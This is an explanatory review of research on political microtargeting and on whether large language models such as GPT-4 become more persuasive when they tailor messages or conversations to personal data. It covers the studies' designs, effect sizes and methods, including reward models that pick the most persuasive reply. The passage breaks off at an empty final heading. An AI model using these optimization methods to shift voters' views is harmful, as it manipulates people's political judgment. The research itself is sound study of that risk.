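# Chloe Wittenberg's microtargeting findings and the debate over AI-personalized political persuasion

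## What did Wittenberg and her co-authors find about microtargeting?

Political microtargeting means using data about individuals to decide which political message each one receives. A campaign that knows a voter's age, party and moral values might show that voter an ad about pensions and show a neighbor one about gun rights. Campaigns have long used rougher versions of this. In 1948, Harry Truman's campaign sent observers ahead of his train to find out what worried each town before he spoke there. In the 2010s, campaigns had more data on individual voters and could more easily send each of them a different ad online.

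Chloe Wittenberg is a political scientist who studies how media change political attitudes. She was a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when she and four colleagues published *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023), which tried to measure what a campaign gains from microtargeting. She finished her doctorate that year and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, according to *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023). By 2025 she was at MIT's Sloan School of Management, according to *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 estimates later became a reference point for the newer question of whether large language models would make personalized persuasion much stronger.

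"Microtargeting" covers two activities. Targeting means choosing which existing message to show a given person. Tailoring, or personalization, means writing or adapting a message for a given person or type of person. The 2023 study tested targeting without tailoring. "Targeting" is also used more loosely to mean picking an audience, such as sending the same reminder to vote to everyone who might stay home. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, excludes that case because nearly all campaigning would otherwise count.

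### Why the effect was in dispute

Much of the public argument goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used personal data from millions of Facebook users to design political ads, including ads for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. After Trump's victory and the Brexit referendum, journalists, watchdogs and legal scholars warned of mass manipulation. Many of them assumed the ads worked, but political scientists mostly doubted it. In *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, Kreiss (2017) called the evidence of harm generally thin and attributed the alarm to anxieties about democracy.

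The doubters based their case on 59 randomized experiments that Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had run on ads from the 2016 presidential race. The effects were small, and the effectiveness of ads "does not vary greatly from person to person or from advertisement to advertisement". Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, quotes this conclusion as the main challenge to claims about targeting. Uniform effects would leave microtargeting with nothing to exploit, whereas small effects could still be worth improving.

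An invented example shows why. The electorate has two equal groups, and the campaign has two ads. The numbers are persuasive effects, which in this literature means percentage points of attitude change compared with a control group that saw no ad.

| Strategy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A for everyone | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ad B for everyone | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| An ad at random | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
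| The better ad for each group | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The best single ad is A, which yields 3 points. Targeting yields 4.5, a gain of 1.5 points, or 50%. In general, the gain from targeting is the average of each person's best available effect minus the average effect of the best single message. If both groups responded alike to each ad, the gain would be zero, no matter how much data the campaign had.

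Targeting helps only if the most persuasive ad differs from one group to another. This requires heterogeneity of effects, meaning that the same ad moves different groups by different amounts, but heterogeneity alone isn't enough. Suppose ad A moved two groups by 5 and 3 points, and ad B moved them by 4 and 1. The groups respond differently, but targeting has no benefit because A is the better choice for both.

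Druckman warns against treating uniform effects as proof that matching messages to audiences is useless. The experiments that found uniform effects mostly used messages that weren't designed for a particular audience, and they tested only a few traits, usually demographics and party. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, for instance, tested only one viewer trait, partisanship. A wider range of messages or traits might reveal differences that these experiments could not detect.

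Jacobs-Harukawa looked for such differences directly, in an online experiment on 28 October 2020, days before the US presidential election. In the first stage, about 1,400 people each saw one of five real anti-Biden ads, chosen at random. A machine-learning model used their answers to estimate how reactions to each ad varied with nine traits, such as age, race, income and ideology. About 850 other people then saw the ad that the model predicted would hurt Biden most with someone like them. Among the 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted, targeting raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points. Targeting had no detectable effect among Democrats and Republicans, or across the sample as a whole.

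Those numbers are large for political advertising, but there are reasons for caution. Two of the nine comparisons (three groups of voters, three outcomes) were significant, and the one on voting intention loses significance under a different statistical model. The baseline matters more here. Jacobs-Harukawa compared targeting with ads picked at random, and in the table above, targeting has an advantage of 1.75 points over random ads but 1.5 over ad A. Part of the apparent benefit of matching can come from not showing people weak ads.

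Jacobs-Harukawa saw the problem and separated "better allocations" (the right ad for the right person) from "better advertisements" (showing the strong ads more often), attributing 98% of the effect among these unaligned voters to better allocations. This only partly answers the question, because a campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data needs to know how targeting compares with the best single message. In the invented example, targeting shows each ad to half the electorate, as random assignment does, so the whole 1.75 points would count as better allocation, even though a campaign could have gained 0.25 of those points by showing everyone ad A.

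### What the 2023 study did

Tappin, Wittenberg and their co-authors Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand built their study around that comparison. MIT News described the procedure in a summary of the paper, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers ran the experiments in 2022 on Lucid, an online survey platform. They imitated a well-organized campaign, which might test many ads on a sample of the public and learn from the results before advertising.

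Wittenberg and her co-authors set up two issue campaigns, one for the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and one against universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. In the pretest, more than 23,000 people either watched one video ad about a policy or, in a control group, received only basic information about it. Druckman says there were 26 messages and that they took different approaches, such as appealing to values or citing experts.

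The pretest produced a ranking of ads by average effect, which identified the best single message for each campaign. It also provided training data for a machine-learning model that estimated how well each ad worked on people with a given profile of attributes. An attribute is any recorded trait that a campaign can use to choose a message, such as party, age, gender or moral values. For each profile, the model selected the ad with the highest predicted effect.

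For the second phase, the researchers recruited more than 5,000 new people. An ad that ranks first in a pretest usually does so partly by luck, and luck plays a larger part when the ranking covers only a subgroup, such as young Republicans. Testing the strategies on the people who had supplied the training data would therefore have overstated how persuasive the strategies were.

The researchers randomly assigned the new participants to a control group or to one of three strategies. Under the best-message strategy, everyone saw the ad that had performed best in the pretest. Under the naive strategy, each person saw a randomly chosen ad, as if the campaign had tested nothing. Under the targeted strategy, each person saw the ad the model selected for them. The researchers also varied the number of attributes the model used, from one to four, to test whether finer targeting made the ads more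 persuasive.

Every participant in the targeted group saw an existing video that others had seen in the pretest. MIT News sometimes calls the targeted ads "tailored", but they were not tailored in the sense used here, because nobody rewrote an ad for anyone.

### What it found

Targeting had a persuasive effect about 70% larger than the best single message and, by Druckman's account, about 200% larger than the naive strategy. Choosing ads by a combination of traits, such as ideology, age and moral values, did no better than choosing them by one trait, such as party.

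The two percentages imply that if a naive ad has an effect of 1 unit, a targeted ad has an effect of 3 and the best single message has an effect of about 1.8. On these rounded figures, a campaign that collects no personal data, but tests its ads and runs the winner, improves on the naive strategy by roughly three quarters. This fits with later work by two of the co-authors. In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) examined how much messages differ in their true average effects. Across three studies of political video ads, the typical spread (the standard deviation) was about as large as the average effect, with a median ratio of 0.95, so an ad one standard deviation above the mean would be nearly twice as persuasive as the average ad. Their best guess of the ratio for public health messages was lower, at 0.4.

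The 70% gain may be small in absolute terms because it is relative to the effect of the best single ad. If that ad raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points, a 70% improvement brings the increase to 3.4 points, or 14 more supporters in a survey of 1,000 people. If the ad raises support by half a point, targeting adds only about a third of a point. Field experiments on political advertising have mostly found small or null effects, so the smaller gain is a real possibility. The percentage is also unstable when the best ad's effect is only a point or two, since an error of one point in estimating that effect can double or halve it.

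The 70% figure is also an average over campaigns on two policies, and Tappin and colleagues found the advantage mainly on one of them. On the other, a campaign would have lost little by showing everyone the same ad. Two issues are too few to tell which result is typical.

In the first experiment, every ad in a campaign promoted the same policy attitude, and the model selected which argument to show each person. In the second, Study 2, the ads concerned different issues, and the model selected which issue to raise with each person, using a partly different set of attributes that included political knowledge, race and education. This resembles a campaign by a group with a broad agenda that wants to shift opinion on whichever issues it can. According to Druckman, targeting in Study 2 did no better than the best single message, while MIT News reports a smaller benefit than in the first experiment.

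Choosing among issues helps less than choosing among arguments. One plausible explanation is that opinions are much easier to change on some issues than on others, because people have heard little about them or have no party line to follow. An ad on one of these issues may persuade nearly every type of voter more than an ad on an issue where opinions are firmly held. Types of voter may still differ in how far they move, but the same ad works best for most of them, so the model gains little by matching ads to types.

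### Why did more attributes not help?

The one-attribute result is the finding that later researchers took up most, and it allows two quite different readings.

If a campaign knew every ad's true effect on every type of person, learning more about people could never reduce the gain from targeting, because a campaign that knows party and age can always ignore age. If the measured gain stays flat as attributes are added, either there was no further gain to find or the researchers could not find it with the data they had.

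On the first reading, the extra traits reveal few useful differences in how people respond to messages. This is plausible because many political traits overlap. Someone's party already predicts much of their ideology and moral values, so adding other traits to a model that includes party improves it little. Earlier evidence that messages have similar effects across people supports this reading, as does some later work. LSE's *Nano targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a study of climate messages in which matching messages to individuals gave no special advantage, and broad appeals could shift attitudes without it. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage from tailoring when GPT-4 wrote the messages.

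The second reading is that the pretest was too small. It had 23,000 people, but spread evenly over 26 ads and a control group, that is only about 850 per ad. If answers on a 100-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented but reasonable figure), the difference between two ads has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is small enough to tell a strong ad from a weak one. If the viewers are split in half by one yes-or-no attribute, the standard error within each half is about 2 points. Four such attributes make 16 types of person, with about 53 viewers per ad in each, and the standard error rises to nearly 6 points, which is larger than most of the effects the model is meant to tell apart.

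A good model does better than this crude division because it pools information across similar types instead of treating each one separately. Even then, the finer the profile, the more often the ad with the highest predicted effect ranks first only by chance. Extra attributes could bring real gains that these mistakes cancel out.

A study from outside politics shows that targeting on more traits can help. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) examines messages that encourage shoppers to choose efficient light bulbs. When messages were matched to people on the ten most influential traits, the average energy intensity of their choices was 1.86, compared with 1.87 for the best uniform message (lower is better). With the top twenty traits, it was 1.84, compared with 1.88. Choosing a light bulb differs from forming a view on immigration policy, and shoppers have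 no party cues to follow, but the result still counts against any general rule that one attribute is enough.

The 2023 data are not enough to tell which reading is right, and both may be partly true. The difference hardly matters to a campaign with an ordinary budget, because few could afford a pretest large enough to find a gain that 23,000 respondents did not reveal. It matters a lot for predictions about microtargeting. Better data and better models will not help if the useful differences between people run out after one trait, but if those differences exist and are just hard to measure, a cheaper way of learning what persuades whom could still make them usable. The study also used only four attributes that people had reported in a survey, so it did not test the thousands of behavioral data points that feature in accounts of Cambridge Analytica.

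### From the survey to a campaign

Participants in these experiments watched a video as part of a survey and then gave their opinion. Outside a survey, voters scroll past ads, talk over them or never receive them, and an ad that nobody watches has no effect. Forced attention therefore probably inflates all of the effects in absolute terms. Its effect on the advantage of targeting is less clear. If people pay more attention to ads that suit them, a survey that makes everyone watch could even understate that advantage.

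A real campaign also has worse information than the researchers did. The researchers asked participants about their traits, whereas a campaign often has to infer voters' traits from purchased records, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Rand told MIT News that campaigns also lack feedback. A company selling products through Facebook can see who buys and keep adjusting its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed.

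People's opinions minutes after seeing an ad also may not predict how they vote weeks later. In another of Wittenberg's experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the effects of political videos and texts had faded only slightly several days later, Zimmerman reports. But the participants weren't hearing from the other side in between, as they would be in an election.

Field evidence suggests that much of an effect measured in a survey can disappear outside it. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on 2 million voters during the 2020 presidential race and found that a large digital advertising campaign had no effect on average turnout, and that its effect varied only slightly with voters' support for Trump. They measured turnout rather than attitudes and did not compare targeting with the best single message, so their result does not contradict the 70% figure, but it is a reason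 not to assume that the figure applies to votes.

Variation across issues is harder to correct for than inattention or bad data, which a researcher can allow for at least roughly. The advantage of targeting was substantial on one policy, much weaker on the other and, in Druckman's reading, absent when the model chose among issues. The study gives a campaign no way to know in advance which of these situations it is in, so the campaign would have to run the pretest to find out.

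## Does personalization help when AI writes the message?

The campaigns that Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues imitated in 2023 could only choose among existing ads. If no video made the right argument for young Republicans, more data about them would not produce one. A large language model removes this limit because it can write a new message for each person in seconds, at almost no cost. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, published in June 2024 by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether writing messages this way makes them more persuasive.

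They started from the 2023 study, which they called "the most extensive evaluation to date", and used it and the contents of real voter databases to choose which attributes to give the model.

### GPT-4 as the campaign's writer

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited Americans through the survey platform Prolific and analyzed answers from 8,587 of them. Everyone first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and one of four issues.

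The experiment ran in July 2023 and used GPT-4, then the strongest public model. The control group read no message. The untailored group read about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote when simply asked to persuade "a person". The correctly tailored group, nearly two-thirds of the sample, read a message that GPT-4 wrote after receiving one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's attributes. The wrongly tailored group read a message written for attributes they did not have, which helps show whether any benefit comes from the match itself. The researchers told GPT-4 to use the attributes to choose arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them.

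The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were as follows. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Untailored | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

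Correctly tailored messages were slightly less persuasive on average than untailored ones, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). Untailored messages were significantly more persuasive on China sanctions and NATO. On digital privacy, correctly tailored messages had a small, nonsignificant advantage, but wrongly tailored ones did just as well, so matching the message to the reader cannot explain it. None of the messages had much effect on support for renewable energy, which was already strong among participants.

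Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not clearly help either. Each additional attribute was associated with an extra 0.13 points of persuasion (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes did not significantly outperform messages based on one. No single attribute worked better than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older more than younger people. They looked for similar differences by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found none. One significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence that older voters are more susceptible to tailoring.

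### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

The difference between correct tailoring and no tailoring was -1.37 points (P = 0.226). These published figures imply a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly -3.6 to +0.9 points.

Tailoring would have had to add about 4.3 points to the untailored message's 6.20 to match the 70% advantage that targeting had in 2023. The interval's upper limit is a gain of 0.9 points, or about 14%, which rules out an advantage that large for this model, this prompt and this set of issues. Even on digital privacy, where tailoring looked best, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4 points, or 63%.

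The result on the number of attributes is less conclusive. By the same method, the interval for each added attribute is about -0.07 to +0.33 points, so going from one attribute to nine could do anything from losing about half a point to gaining about 2.6. A campaign with a detailed demographic profile might still do somewhat better than one that knows only a voter's party.

If anything, tailoring had an easier test here than in the 2023 study. Hackenburg and Margetts call their untailored condition the "best message", but nobody had tested these messages to find the best one, as the 2023 researchers did with their ads. Even so, GPT-4's tailored messages did not outperform the untailored ones.

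### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

In the 2023 study, the model that chose the ads had pretest data on how different types of people responded to each one. GPT-4 had to tailor a message to, say, a 60-year-old Republican nurse using only a list of attributes and an instruction to persuade, with no data on how anyone had responded to any message.

The lack of response data also helps explain how tailoring could make a message worse. A campaign that selects ads using a large enough pretest can use the ad that performed best overall whenever matching offers no benefit. A model that writes for a profile has no test results to fall back on, so it may drop the strongest general argument for sanctions on China for one that is supposed to appeal to nurses. If that argument doesn't appeal to them, the message becomes less persuasive.

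Together, the studies suggest that information about how people respond to messages is more useful for persuasion than information about who they are. Neither study tests this directly, and comparing them can't settle it because they also differ in issues, format and sample. A direct test would have a language model write many versions of a message, try them on a large sample, and use the results to choose versions for new people.

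Hackenburg and Margetts offer explanations of their own. The most persuasive case for a policy may rest on features of the issue that appeal to most people, which would leave little for tailoring to add. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. They cite an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the range of political opinion in 22 American demographic groups.

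Their remaining explanation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Earlier research suggests this training pushes models toward the most common view within a group. A model could then be right about the average Democrat and still write messages that many Democrats find stereotyped.

The last two explanations depend on the abilities of a particular model, so they might not apply to a better one, while the first would apply to any writer, human or machine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data.

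### The objection from psychology

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion at the business schools of Northwestern and Columbia, objected in a letter to the journal. They argued that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that tailoring to simple demographics would probably produce a null result. Their own research uses psychological traits, such as personality and moral values.

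Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that the tailoring was weak. In their data, readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. This suggests that readers could barely tell when a message suited people like them, and so that the experiment tested only light tailoring.

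They rejected the argument about demographics, replying that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns have this data, whereas psychological profiles are much harder to get. They added that their large randomized experiment measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited.

The point about availability holds for what an ordinary campaign can do now, but it doesn't settle what a campaign with richer data could do. Demographics do predict attitudes, but that doesn't show they can predict which argument will change someone's mind. Party, for example, is an excellent predictor of someone's view of immigration, yet the same ad may shift Democrats' and Republicans' views by the same amount.

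### Evidence for matching messages to personality

Two of the papers in dispute appeared early in 2024. In one of them, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. They asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT for messages suited to a psychological trait, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" or a climate appeal built on loyalty. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant.

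Most of these effects are on how people judged the messages. In some studies, participants said which of two ads they found more effective, or divided 100 points among five climate speeches by how persuasive they found each one. None of the studies measured whether anyone changed their mind about climate policy. The researchers also asked how much people would pay or donate, as a proxy for behavior, and found weaker effects. In a preregistered experiment that showed each person only one message per topic, matching improved ratings of both an iPhone ad and a climate speech but did not significantly change how much people were willing to pay or donate.

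Only the last of the seven studies compared personalized messages with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had. The personalized ad for a weekend in Rome earned higher ratings than a generic one and raised the amount people said they would spend by $117. A personalized ad for Nike sneakers had no significant advantage. The Rome result is evidence that tailoring can beat a generic message, but we can infer little about political persuasion from one success in two tests, both of consumer ads.

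In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took real political ads shown to British Facebook users, scored each for its appeal to people high in openness to experience (a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty), and asked participants to rate how persuasive the ads were. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads to appeal to people high or low in openness, and ran the same test on about 800 people for each model.

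Readers found an ad less persuasive the further it was from their own level of openness, but the effects were small, and they were weaker for the AI rewrites than for the ads campaigns had actually run. On a five-point scale, each additional standard deviation of mismatch was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.08 lower for the real ads, 0.03 lower for the ChatGPT versions, and 0.01 lower for the GPT-3 versions. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

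Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and measured attitudes or intentions. That correlation makes ratings somewhat informative, but people could still rate many messages as persuasive without being persuaded by them.

The comparison is a bigger problem than the outcome. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched ads with badly matched ones, and so did most of the studies by Matz and colleagues, who acknowledge that their effects could come from mismatched messages doing badly. The NATO results in the table above show how misleading this comparison can be. Correctly tailored messages were nearly six times as persuasive as wrongly tailored ones, which alone would suggest that personalization works well, but the untailored message was more persuasive than either.

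### A second null result on attitudes

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) measured people's attitudes before and after they read a message from GPT-4. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on the role of teachers' political views in schools. The messages argued against each participant's initial position. In each experiment, one group read a generic message and another read one tailored to the reader's background and views. Other groups had short conversations with the model.

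Nearly all the treatments shifted attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that tailoring would increase the effect, but they detected no increase. They estimated that the experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. A 70% improvement, as in 2023, would add 1.75 points to a 2.5-point effect, so they had a reasonable chance of detecting one that large, but little chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

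Argyle and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 tailored a message, it changed the presentation but mostly kept the main argument. They converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning, and the generic and tailored messages formed distinct clusters. When they reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the clusters largely overlapped.

This suited their experiment, which was meant to isolate the effect of customization, but it supports the complaint that tailoring in such studies is shallow. In 2023, by contrast, the choice was among ads that took different approaches. If people differ mainly in which arguments persuade them, a model that adjusts only tone and framing will miss most of the benefit of personalization.

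Giving the model more information may not fix this. Matz and colleagues had planned to tailor ads to each person's whole personality profile. In pretests, however, ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of combining them into a message for a particular kind of person, so the researchers used a single trait. A similar problem could explain why using nine attributes did no better than using one in the Oxford experiment.

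Researchers on both sides of the debate cite the 2023 study by Wittenberg and her co-authors. Simchon and colleagues list it among the evidence that microtargeting works, even with a single attribute, while Argyle and colleagues list it among studies with "more muted and conditional results". Both descriptions are fair, given how much the result varied between policies.

### Newer tests of ads and donation appeals

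More recent work on static messages has mostly moved away from politics, and some of it measures behavior. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities after reading a short post for each. GPT-4.5 or a human had written each post, either for a general audience, for the reader's demographic group or for a different group. The groups combined age, gender, political leaning and religiosity.

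In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized posts attracted 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a statistically significant difference. This was a relative gain of about 23%, but only about a quarter of a cent in cash.

The second result combines human and AI posts, and there is reason to doubt that the AI posts produced it. The researchers reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first experiment but changed the human writing. In the second experiment, members of the public competed for a prize by writing personalized appeals for people like themselves. Participants also rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalized posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7. Still, Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much personalization helped, so the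 question remains open.

Tailoring a message to the wrong reader did clearer harm. In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive when it had written them for the wrong group. The wrongly tailored political messages of 2024 also had about half the effect of untailored ones. A campaign that misjudges voters' traits risks a similar loss of persuasiveness, which it can avoid by sending everyone the same message.

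In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in Britain instead of testing them only in surveys. The ads promoted a nonpolitical newspaper article to women, men, adults under 25 and adults over 54. Personalized versions did not significantly increase likes, comments, shares or other engagement, and some reduced it in particular groups. Survey answers predicted these results poorly, since most groups said they preferred the version without personalization, but it did no better than the others on Meta's platforms.

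The Meta test was not a true randomized experiment. The platform split the audience among the ads, but within each group it favored showing the ad to people it predicted would engage. The results therefore reflect both the appeal of the text and the platform's targeting. An advertiser would face the same conditions, but likes and shares don't show whether an ad changed anyone's opinion.

Personalizing by personality has had mixed results in advertising too. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, report that people high in openness responded better than others to a phone ad that GPT-3.5 had written for that trait. An ad written for people high in neuroticism had no such advantage. This experiment, first released in 2024, also lacked a generic ad for comparison. The new part of the paper used GPT-5 and other recent models to write ads without personalization, based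 on general appeals such as expert authority or popularity. Participants preferred the AI's ads to human ones 59% of the time. This fits what Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, that the persuasive strength of language models may lie in their generic messages.

Teeny and Matz still expect personalization to help. In 2026 they reviewed the field in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* and proposed classifying studies by the personal data they use, the complexity of the tailoring and the way the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's article about the review, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), reports that individualized messages usually beat generic ones in existing research, but that AI is for now more useful for targeting ads than for personalizing messages. Other researchers see more mixed results. The literature summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (November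 2026) cites both the positive findings and large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

The null results on political attitudes come from GPT-4, and none of these personalization tests used a model newer than GPT-4.5, so the results may understate what current models can do. The null results also come from static messages, which cannot respond to the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggested in 2024 that personalization might also matter more in conversation.

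## Does personalization matter more in conversation?

In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's objections with new arguments, whereas a static message gives it only one chance to use information about the reader. When Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discussed their null result in an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hackenburg thought it plausible, "perhaps even likely", that microtargeting would be more effective in a longer exchange, where the model "has more room" to use information about a person.

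Researchers have since tested this on tens of thousands of people. The best-known result in favor of personalization rested partly on a calculation error, and the largest experiment found a benefit of less than half a percentage point.

### Debates against GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or each other in writing for ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned sides and one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each debater wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion.

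Before the debate, participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In half the conditions, the opponent saw these answers, and GPT-4 was prompted to use them to find arguments that would persuade that participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

In the most quoted result, personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half of the people who face an ordinary opponent end up above some point on the agreement scale, the odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1. An 81.2% increase makes the odds 1.812, which is a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. If only 20% end up above that point, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453, which is a probability of 31.2%.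 The same 81.2% increase in odds therefore adds 14 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, and in both cases the number of people above that point rises by less than 81%.

It also matters what the figure compares. Salvi and colleagues measured each type of opponent against a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
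| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | -16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | -15.7% | -42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with a model. To isolate the effect of the data, we have to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The odds are 48.7% higher with the data (1.812/1.219 = 1.487).

In 2025 Salvi and colleagues reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the value to P = 0.07 in *Author Correction*, with a confidence interval from -2.9% to +127.6%, and withdrew that conclusion. They attribute the nonsignificant result to the small number of debates in each condition. By the conversion above, personalized GPT-4 would be more persuasive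 about 60% of the time, excluding ties, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The best estimate is still a large benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

A month after the correction, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) repeated the original reading in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They cited the 81.2% as confirming that personalization is "a decisive factor", although they correctly described what the figure compares.

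The debate format limits how far the result applies to ordinary chatbots. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had been told to argue. The measure therefore partly captures how well an opponent stops people from talking themselves into an assigned position, a problem a campaign chatbot wouldn't normally face. GPT-4 also wrote only one or two sentences per stage, so choosing the right argument may matter more than it does when a model has room to list every argument it has.

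Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalized and plain versions of GPT-4. They suspect that the personalized version raised different issues. That would be deeper tailoring than the changes in presentation that Argyle and colleagues saw in static messages.

### A test on 77,000 people in Britain

Tappin, Hewitt and Rand, who wrote the 2023 study with Wittenberg and Berinsky, joined Hackenburg, Margetts and others for a much larger test. Wittenberg and Berinsky did not take part. The July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal Science published that December, describes experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

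The researchers randomized whether the model had personal data, and they tried several ways of using it. The simplest added the participant's initial attitude score and written explanation of it to the model's prompt. Another fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's attitude, explanation and nine further attributes, including party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The most elaborate used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the participant's attitude. At each turn, it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates, with or without the personal data.

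Personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Since the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, this is a gain of about 5%, compared with the 70% that targeting added in 2023. Other changes did more:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
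| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Reward model, on open-source models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, on commercial models | 0.63 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The researchers conclude that persuasive power will come more from post-training and prompting than from personalization. This is clear for prompting, but for post-training it depends on the case, because the reward model made commercial models more persuasive by only slightly more than personal data did for models overall. The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, which outsiders can't inspect.

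Unlike GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment, the personalized reward model had data on how people had responded. It learned from 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured attitude change, about half of which included personal data. Personal data still gave it an advantage of less than a point.

This counts against the idea that collecting enough response data would yield a large benefit. It doesn't rule the idea out, because 56,283 conversations spread over 707 issues is only about 80 per issue. All the candidate replies also came from the same model with the same prompt, so there may have been few real differences among them to exploit.

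The estimated benefit of personalization in conversation, 0.43 points, falls inside the 2024 experiment's interval for static messages, roughly -3.6 to +0.9. The two results therefore give no evidence that personalization matters more in conversation. Hackenburg's expectation could still be right in direction, but the results suggest that any benefit in conversation is small.

### Persuasion by volume, and its cost

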